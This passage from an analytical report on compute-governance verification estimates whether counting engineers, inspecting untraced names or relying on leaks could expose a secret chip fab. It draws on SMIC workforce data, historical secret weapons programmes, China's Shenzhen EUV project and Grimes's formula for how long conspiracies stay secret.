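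Double counting hides missing people. An engineer who changes jobs in June may be on one company's list in May and another's in July. If this happened to 5% of the 12,300 who leave their jobs each year, the declared total would include about 600 people twice, enough to hide several missing small crews. Counting everyone on the same day would prevent most double counting.

False records are worse than honest mistakes because the state can make them exactly as large as it needs. To hide 100 missing engineers, it could add 100 names to the payroll of a company with 20,000 employees, and the totals would match.

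China's economic census gives some idea of how accurate a large official count can be. *The Fifth National Economic Census Achieved Major Outcomes*, from the National Bureau of Statistics of China, reports that a later check of the census for the end of 2023 found a combined error rate of 4.7 per thousand, or 0.47%. If that were the standard error of a count of 100,000 engineers, the threshold for noticing a gap would be about 1,550 engineers.

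The real threshold could be higher or lower, because the census figure is the error rate in the data that respondents filled in, according to the Chinese announcement published by the Mengcheng County Government. Wrong entries might cancel out in the total, or they might all push it the same way. The census also combined tax, business and other official records, which a foreign verifier may not get to see. And the government that checked the census is the one a verifier would suspect of running the fab. The bureau investigated people who broke the census rules, but that would not protect against false figures that the state itself wanted.

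Matching people by name would work much better than subtracting totals. SMIC says it has labour contracts with all its full-time employees and pays their social insurance, so records of individuals should exist. A verifier with access to them could list everyone who once worked in a fab and look for each person in current records. The error would come only from people nobody can trace. If 2% of 100,000 engineers are normally untraceable, and the verifier knows that share to within a tenth of its value, σ is about 200 and the threshold about 670. The 2% and the tenth are both invented, but this threshold is probably near the lowest possible with a national count. It is still higher than every crew estimate.

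### Counting only rare specialists

An alternative is to count a smaller group that every secret fab needs, such as lithography engineers. Suppose a country has 5,000 advanced lithography engineers. In the central case for the smallest target, a secret fab would have about eight lithography engineers if its process and equipment engineers were divided evenly among the nine kinds of step.

With an error of 1%, σ is 50 and the threshold is about 165. The number of missing people has fallen from 100 to eight, but those eight are about 5% of the threshold, compared with 3% when the analyst counted everyone. The percentage is higher because lithography engineers make up 8% of the crew but only 5% of the country's engineers. At the same percentage error, counting a specialty works better than counting everyone whenever the specialty is a larger share of the crew than of the country's engineers.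 But to notice eight missing people out of 5,000, the analyst would need to count to within two or three people.

The comparison reverses if errors are independent, as they might be in a good count by name. If each engineer has a 2% chance of being untraceable for innocent reasons, about 2,000 of 100,000 will be, give or take 45. The threshold is then about 150, and a secret crew of 100 is two thirds of that. Of the 5,000 lithography engineers, about 100 will be untraceable, give or take 10. The threshold is then 33, and the secret fab's eight lithography engineers are only a quarter of that. Because random errors partly cancel in a large group, counting only lithography engineers reduces the error by less than it reduces the number of missing engineers.

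Counting specialists works only if the group is tiny. The table uses the same 2% rate, but with exact probabilities for the smaller groups, where the 3.3σ formula is too rough.

| Specialists in the country | Untraceable for innocent reasons, on average | Smallest gap the count would notice |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 33 |
| 600 | 12 | 12 |
| 300 | 6 | 9 |
| 200 | 4 | 7 |
| 80 | 1.6 | 5 |

A count would therefore reveal a secret fab that needs eight specialists only if the country had about 270 or fewer of them. China may not have many more than that for lithography at 7 nm. If SMIC's advanced lines have 2,000 to 2,600 engineers and a ninth of them work on lithography, those lines have 220 to 290 lithography engineers. Former employees and engineers at other companies could easily double that number, in which case about 12 people might have to be missing before a count showed it. The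 largest target would need more lithography engineers than the smallest, perhaps enough to reach 12.

The group that has taken a new process from its first wafers to a usable yield is probably smaller still. SMIC has 2,403 research and development staff, and presumably only some of them have led such work. The company also has a wider list of the 4,616 people who have taken part in the share scheme it started in 2021 for managers and important technical staff. Its annual report also covers the shareholdings of its "core technicians". A verifier could start from lists like these and ask SMIC's managers which people they most need to keep.

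The state can respond by training more specialists. SMIC runs a three-year programme to turn new graduates into experienced technical staff. Trainees from a similar programme in a secret project would never be on the verifier's list. They would be less skilled than the listed specialists, but a fab that copied a working process might need only two or three veterans to guide them. A gap of two or three is below the threshold in every row of the table.

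### What no count can see

A perfect count would still miss undeclared production inside a declared fab, because the engineers there would keep their declared jobs. It would also miss an engineer who stayed on a declared payroll but worked two days a week at a secret fab.

A verifier might look for such people by checking whether a declared fab has more staff than its output requires. SMIC's figures suggest this would be very hard. Between 2022 and 2024, its electricity use rose by 42% while its workforce shrank by 11%. If an analyst in 2022 had used electricity as a rough measure of production and assumed that staff would grow in proportion to it, they would have expected about 30,600 employees in 2024, but SMIC had 19,186. An estimate that is off by more than 11,000 people could not reveal 100 surplus engineers.

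Counts also miss engineers who left before the first count. If 100 engineers have already moved to a secret site when the agreement begins, the analyst's starting total doesn't include them, so even careful later counts won't show a gap. Chips have the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten find that detecting what a state hid before joining an agreement is the part most likely to fail.

A verifier could use old payrolls, tax records and university lists to reconstruct the workforce as it was several years earlier, and then trace those people forward. This could help because the state might not have thought to falsify such records at the time. But the longer the period, the more people disappear for ordinary reasons. SMIC's workforce shrank by 2,433 between 2022 and 2024, and a crew of 100 would have been 4% of that decline.

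Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem. Baker recounts that they checked states' accounts of their declared nuclear material, but the system was designed mainly for declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Nuclear material is also easier to account for than engineers, because inspectors can measure it on the spot, while engineers can change careers.

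### Using the count to decide whom to look for

A count can be useful without proving a violation. After the failures in Iraq and elsewhere, states strengthened the nuclear system. Inspectors now combine tips from intelligence agencies with their own analysis to identify suspicious sites to investigate. Baker found no known major failures under the strengthened system, although few states are known to have tried to cheat it. A gap in the number of engineers could be another tip for inspectors to investigate.

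If an alarm leads only to further questions, the verifier can tolerate more false alarms. With a 30% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real gap, the smallest detectable gap falls from 3.3σ to about 1.4σ. For 100,000 engineers counted to within 1%, that is still about 1,400 people.

The verifier would also learn almost nothing about a small crew from an alarm in such a count. Suppose the verifier sees a 5% chance that a secret fab with 100 missing engineers exists. With σ at 1,000 and the original alarm level, the alarm goes off 5% of the time without the fab and 6.1% of the time with it. An alarm then raises the chance that the fab exists from 5% to about 6%.

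A list of untraced people is much more useful than a total, because inspectors can go and look for them. Suppose a count by name leaves 2,000 people untraced, and 100 of them work in the secret fab. If inspectors choose 60 names at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one works there. If 100 lithography engineers are untraced and eight work in the fab, inspectors need only 30 names for the same chance. The specialist list did badly as a statistical test, but here it halves the number of people inspectors have to look for.

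Inspectors who choose a crew member's name must still recognise that the person belongs to the crew, and a failure to find someone isn't proof, because some innocent people will be hard to find too. Suppose inspectors normally fail to find 5% of innocent people and never find anyone from the crew. With the same 5% error rates as before, they would have to look for about 320 of the 2,000 before the excess of missing people became clear. The state could also bring crew members to interviews with a convincing story about another job. Inspectors would then have to check the story, for instance by visiting the supposed workplace unannounced.

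If the state instead keeps the crew on declared payrolls under their own names, none of them will be on the untraced list. But inspectors could choose names from the payrolls and ask to see those people at work. With 100 absent engineers spread among 100,000, inspectors would need about 3,000 spot checks for a 95% chance of choosing one. If all 100 were supposedly at a company with 20,000 employees, about 600 checks would be enough.

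All of this needs far more access than a count of totals, and a state might refuse it for reasons that have nothing to do with a fab. Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify what should happen after a violation is discovered, and that is harder to decide when there is only a suspicion. An agreement would have to settle in advance how many people inspectors may ask to meet, and what happens if the state can't produce them.

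## How long secret programmes of this size have stayed secret

Even if a secret fab has too few engineers to be found by counting them, one person who talks can expose it. Past secret programmes are the best evidence of how soon that happens, although most of them made weapons and several employed far more people than a secret fab would.

| Programme and approximate start | People | Years until outsiders knew | Who found out | What gave it away |
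|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942 | About 129,000 at its peak | Under 2 | Soviet intelligence | Spies inside the project |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons, 1971 | A few hundred | 6 | Soviet, then American intelligence | Images of a test site |
| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment, 1981 | Several thousand | 10 | American intelligence and UN inspectors | A defector |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, 2000 | Unknown | 2 | An exile group | Probably people inside Iran |
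| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, 2006 | Unknown | At most 3 | Western intelligence | Probably both people and images |
| Soviet Biopreparat, 1974 | About 30,000 | 15 | British intelligence | A defector |
| Shenzhen lithography project, 2019 | Unknown, with thousands in the wider effort | 6 | Reuters | People who knew about it |

The years of secrecy run from the start of secret work until a rival government, an exile group or the press knew about it. These figures are rough because some starting dates are debatable and intelligence agencies may have known more than they admitted.

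### Secret weapons programmes

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the United States. Most of its 129,000 workers did not know what they were making, and the American public learned of it only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. The Soviet Union learned of it much earlier, from a handful of sources inside the project. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, was passing secrets to a Soviet courier in New York by early 1944.

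The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed the project, using something like workforce accounting. In 1942 he looked through Western physics journals and saw that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and that the leading researchers were not publishing on other subjects either. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Their silence stood out because they had been publishing regularly. The same method would probably reveal less about a secret fab, since most fab engineers publish nothing.

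South Africa's nuclear weapons programme was much closer in size to a secret fab. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, 250 people ran its uranium enrichment plant in three shifts, seven days a week. The organisation that built the bombs had about 100 employees in the early 1980s and 300 by 1989, only about half of whom worked directly on weapons.

The first work on the bomb, in 1972 and 1973, involved even fewer people, a small team at a propellant factory whose managers may not have known what the team was doing. By contrast, the government announced the enrichment programme in 1970, with a civilian explanation, because it thought too many people and organisations knew about the programme to keep its existence secret.

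Outsiders discovered the weapons programme in 1977, when Soviet intelligence detected preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert and alerted the United States. A human source may have revealed the programme earlier. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union, later said that Soviet officials had shown the Americans evidence of it in 1976.

The discovery stopped the test, but South Africa continued the programme and completed six nuclear devices and part of a seventh. It admitted this only in 1993, sixteen years after the programme came under strong suspicion. According to the preface of *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020), most analysts had assumed in the 1980s that the programme existed.

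Iraq began enriching uranium in secret after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981. Its purchases attracted attention. In March 1990, for example, British customs officers at Heathrow Airport seized electrical parts suitable for nuclear detonators. But Western agencies missed Iraq's main enrichment method, which used huge electromagnets. International inspectors missed it too, although they regularly visited a research centre where some of the work took place. An Iraqi engineer who defected after the 1991 Gulf War revealed the method, and inspectors then photographed trucks carrying the equipment away.

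Iran hid small-scale enrichment work for about 17 years, but kept its first large plant secret for only about two. An exile group named the site, Natanz, in August 2002. The group credited sources inside Iran, though some analysts suspect that an intelligence agency had supplied the information. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed a second plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow, and said they had known about it for some time. Neither plant has a reliable public headcount. A large plant needs more workers than a laboratory, but it also needs more construction and equipment, so Iran's experience can't show which of these contributed most to exposure.

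Biopreparat is the strongest evidence that a large workforce can keep a secret. The Soviet Union set it up in the 1970s as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation that secretly developed biological weapons. Western governments suspected the Soviet Union had such weapons, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The West did not learn how large Biopreparat was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

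Fuchs and Pasechnik both had unusually good access to secret information. A builder or technician could have revealed far less, so the number of well-informed people probably matters more to secrecy than the total number of staff.

### The lithography project in Shenzhen

The closest case in chipmaking is the Shenzhen laboratory that is trying to copy ASML's EUV machines. ASML has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters traces the laboratory to a six-year government effort to make China self-sufficient in chips. In 2019 China began a drive to hire chip experts from abroad, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000.

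The team finished its prototype in early 2025. The machine fills almost a whole factory floor and produces EUV light. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Nobody has reported how many people work in the laboratory. Reuters counts only a team of about 100 recent graduates, whose desks each have a camera, and does not give the number of former ASML engineers. With support staff, the laboratory might employ a few hundred people, about as many as a small secret fab, but that is a guess. Few of the thousands of engineers in the wider effort probably know the whole plan.

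One recruit received an identity card with a false name along with the signing bonus, and then recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. Nobody outside the compound was supposed to know what they were building, or even that they were there.

The project still became public because people talked. Reuters relied on at least five unnamed people who knew about the project or about China's recruitment of chip experts. It also spoke to two ASML employees in the Netherlands who said Huawei's recruiters had approached them. Such people never joined the crew and have less reason to protect it, which makes them useful to a verifier. Inspectors could ask engineers in declared fabs, and abroad, whether a recruiter has offered them a job but refused to describe it.

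Some related work was visible in public records. Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources, joined an optics institute in Shanghai, where Lin's team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Another institute advertised online for lithography researchers with "uncapped" salaries. An analyst would have learned from these records that China was recruiting EUV specialists, but not that a prototype was running in Shenzhen.

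ASML had employed these engineers but gave no public sign that it knew what they were building, which suggests that missing engineers are easy to overlook. In April 2025, when the prototype already existed, its chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. That may still prove right for commercial machines, and ASML may have known more than it said.

Little seems to have changed since the project became public. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described China as having an EUV prototype that had made no chips. It put China's planned output of even the older deep ultraviolet machines at five a year, compared with ASML's 130. Optics remain a weakness. Reuters' sources blamed the prototype's shortcomings largely on the difficulty of getting lenses and mirrors like those made by the German company Zeiss. In September,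 *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the flagship deep ultraviolet machine from China's toolmakers used lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

Chinese companies have also begun to advertise their progress. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) describes an EUV light source from Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up. The company says that 90% of the components are Chinese and promises a commercial product in three to five years. The light source is separate from the Shenzhen prototype. The experts Jo cites doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade, and they think such announcements may be meant to attract funding or to persuade the United States to relax its export controls. If some officials also wanted the Shenzhen prototype to become known, its exposure is weaker evidence that people can't keep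 such a secret.

The Shenzhen project also broke no agreement. A state that expected inspections and penalties would probably guard a secret fab more closely, but its staff would know that inspectors were ready to listen and might protect them.

### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a secret can last. Grimes wanted to show that popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, would require too many people to keep quiet. The model assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret and that people leak independently of one another. If N people keep a secret for t years, and each has a probability p of exposing it in any year, the expected number of leaks is N × p × t. The chance of at least one is then:

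chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−N × p × t)

This simplified version of the formula is accurate when N × p is small. Grimes's preferred value of p is 4.09 in a million. For 1,000 people over five years, the expected number of leaks is 1,000 × 0.00000409 × 5, or about 0.02, so the chance of exposure is about 2%.

This leak rate is surprisingly low, given that the paper's abstract says conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable". At this rate, 1,000 people would have an even chance of keeping their secret for about 170 years.

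Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it became public, then calculated p from the number of people involved and the number of years the secret lasted.

| Scandal | People assumed | Years | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
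| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate, to favour the conspirators. For 1,000 people over five years, that rate gives a 2% chance of exposure, while the FBI's rate, which is 60 times higher, gives 71%. With only three cases to fit, the estimate depends on which scandal a secret fab most resembles.

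The headcounts are doubtful too. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes counted whole institutions instead of the people who knew the secret. His PRISM estimate uses the agency's entire staff of 30,000. If only 1,000 of them knew, the leak rate, p, would be about 30 times higher. Grimes acknowledges this and deliberately chose large headcounts to get a minimum value for p.

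Hagen also argues that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, so their work was hardly secret in the way a hidden fab would be. The people who exposed the scandals worked for the institutions but had not taken part in the wrongdoing. A secret fab might have few such bystanders, since nearly everyone inside would be taking part in the project.

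Grimes's full formula also has a problem with very large groups. It replaces N × p with 1 − (1 − p)^N, which can't exceed one, so even a million careless people would need three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. The 2016 paper gives 3.17 years for a secret shared by 714,000 drug company employees. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) converts the same p to a weekly rate and gets 45 weeks for 887,000 employees. Most of the difference comes from counting in weeks instead of years. The simplified formula avoids this problem, and for a few hundred people it gives nearly the same result as the full one.

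The model covers only leaks from inside, which is its most serious gap for a secret fab. It leaves out satellites, suspicious customs officers and foreign intelligence services that pay for information. A spy service looks for the person most likely to talk instead of waiting for someone to feel guilty or careless, and it may keep what it learns secret. Soviet intelligence found South Africa's test site, but the model would not count that as a leak.

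### How different the leak rates are

The same method gives about 1.5 leaks per million people per year for Biopreparat, which had 30,000 people over 15 years. For the Shenzhen laboratory, with six years of secrecy, the rate is about 385 if 300 people know its purpose. Both rates are crude, and the second relies on a guessed headcount, but they differ by a factor of 250.

A secret fab would probably have to stay secret for about five years, including up to two years of construction and installation and three years of production. The table applies the different leak rates to that period. It uses the earlier estimates of how many people would have to know, which are about 70 for undeclared production inside a declared fab, about 295 for a new secret fab with the middle target, and just under 600 for one with the largest target.

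| Leak rate taken from | 70 people | 295 people | 600 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| PRISM | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2% |
| FBI forensics | 8% | 30% | 52% | 71% |
| Shenzhen, if 300 people knew | 13% | 43% | 69% | 85% |

For a crew of 295, the chance of exposure ranges from almost zero to nearly half, depending on how likely each person is to talk. That likelihood probably depends on how they were chosen, what they believe about the project, how severely the state would punish them and whether anyone outside is asking. The Soviet Union could make it very hard for Biopreparat's scientists to leave, but a state would have less control over the engineers in a secret fab if it relied on people with homes and relatives abroad.

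For a leak to expose a programme, people also have to believe it. Hagen notes that confessions and rumours often fail to establish that a conspiracy happened, because so many are false. After the Sverdlovsk outbreak, Western experts argued for years about what had killed the victims. One engineer's story might not prove that a secret fab exists, but inspectors could use it to decide which building to visit.

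### Programmes that nobody found

The first table includes only programmes that eventually came to light. If many others never did, the table understates how long secrets last. Grimes mentions this possible bias but thinks that the generous headcounts more than offset it. Hagen is less convinced, because nobody can count the conspiracies that remain hidden.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing cases could matter. The seven programmes in the table lasted about 44 years in total before discovery, or one discovery per 6.3 programme-years. At that rate, a secret fab would have a 55% chance of discovery within five years. If seven more programmes had each run for ten years and never come to light, the rate would be seven discoveries in 114 programme-years, and the chance would fall to 26%. The seven extra programmes are hypothetical, and the real number could be zero or a hundred.

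Programmes that governments later opened to inspectors provide a little evidence about how long secrets last, because inspectors can find things that never leaked. When South Africa invited inspectors in, they discovered a small test bunker that the weapons programme had built in three months in 1985, inside a military artillery range. Kelley, one of the inspectors, lists it among the few sites they had not known about. So a small site could stay unknown for eight years even when outsiders strongly suspected the programme it belonged to. But a bunker that engineers visit occasionally is much easier to overlook than a fab that runs for years.

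Some missing cases may be secret programmes that a state cancelled before they achieved anything. Their secrecy matters less to a verifier than the secrecy of programmes that finished their work undetected.

A secret fab could need to stay hidden only until it has made its chips. Hagen, drawing on the philosopher David Coady, points out that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. Four of the seven known programmes stayed hidden for more than five years, and including any undiscovered ones that lasted as long would raise that share. If inspectors found the fab in its sixth year, the chips might already be in use.

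### How much headcount matters

The historical cases show no clear link between how many people worked on a programme and how long it stayed secret. Spies reached the largest programme in less than two years, while the second largest stayed secret for about 15. South Africa's programme, with a few hundred people, stayed secret for about six years, as did the Shenzhen project. With only seven cases, differences between countries and periods could easily hide a moderate effect of headcount.

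More people should still mean more risk, other things being equal. Ross argues in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that statistical arguments like Grimes's cannot rule out small conspiracies that never need new members. A secret fab would only partly fit that description. Its core crew could stay small, but the fab would have to replace people who fell ill or left, and it would keep dealing with suppliers and repair specialists. Each new person could leak the secret, and so could each candidate who turned down a job.

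To include discovery from outside, we can add an annual rate q to the formula:

chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−(N × p + q) × t)

Suppose q, the rate of exposure through satellites, purchases and foreign spies, is 0.1 a year, an invented figure. Over five years, the chance of exposure would be 39% even if nobody on the crew ever talked. At the PRISM leak rate, increasing the number of people who know from 295 to 600 would hardly change the chance of exposure. At the Shenzhen rate, it would raise the chance from 66% to 81%. Headcount therefore makes much difference only when people are fairly likely to talk.

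In practice, q would also grow with the project, since a larger fab needs more machines, electricity and construction. This fits Iran's experience, where small-scale work stayed hidden for 17 years and a large plant stayed hidden for two. But most of the growth in q comes from the site and its purchases, not from the number of engineers. If a state moved from the smallest target to the middle one, it would make ten times as much computing power, but the number of people who had to know would rise only from about 270 to 295. At any fixed leak rate, that adds about 9% to the expected number of leaks.
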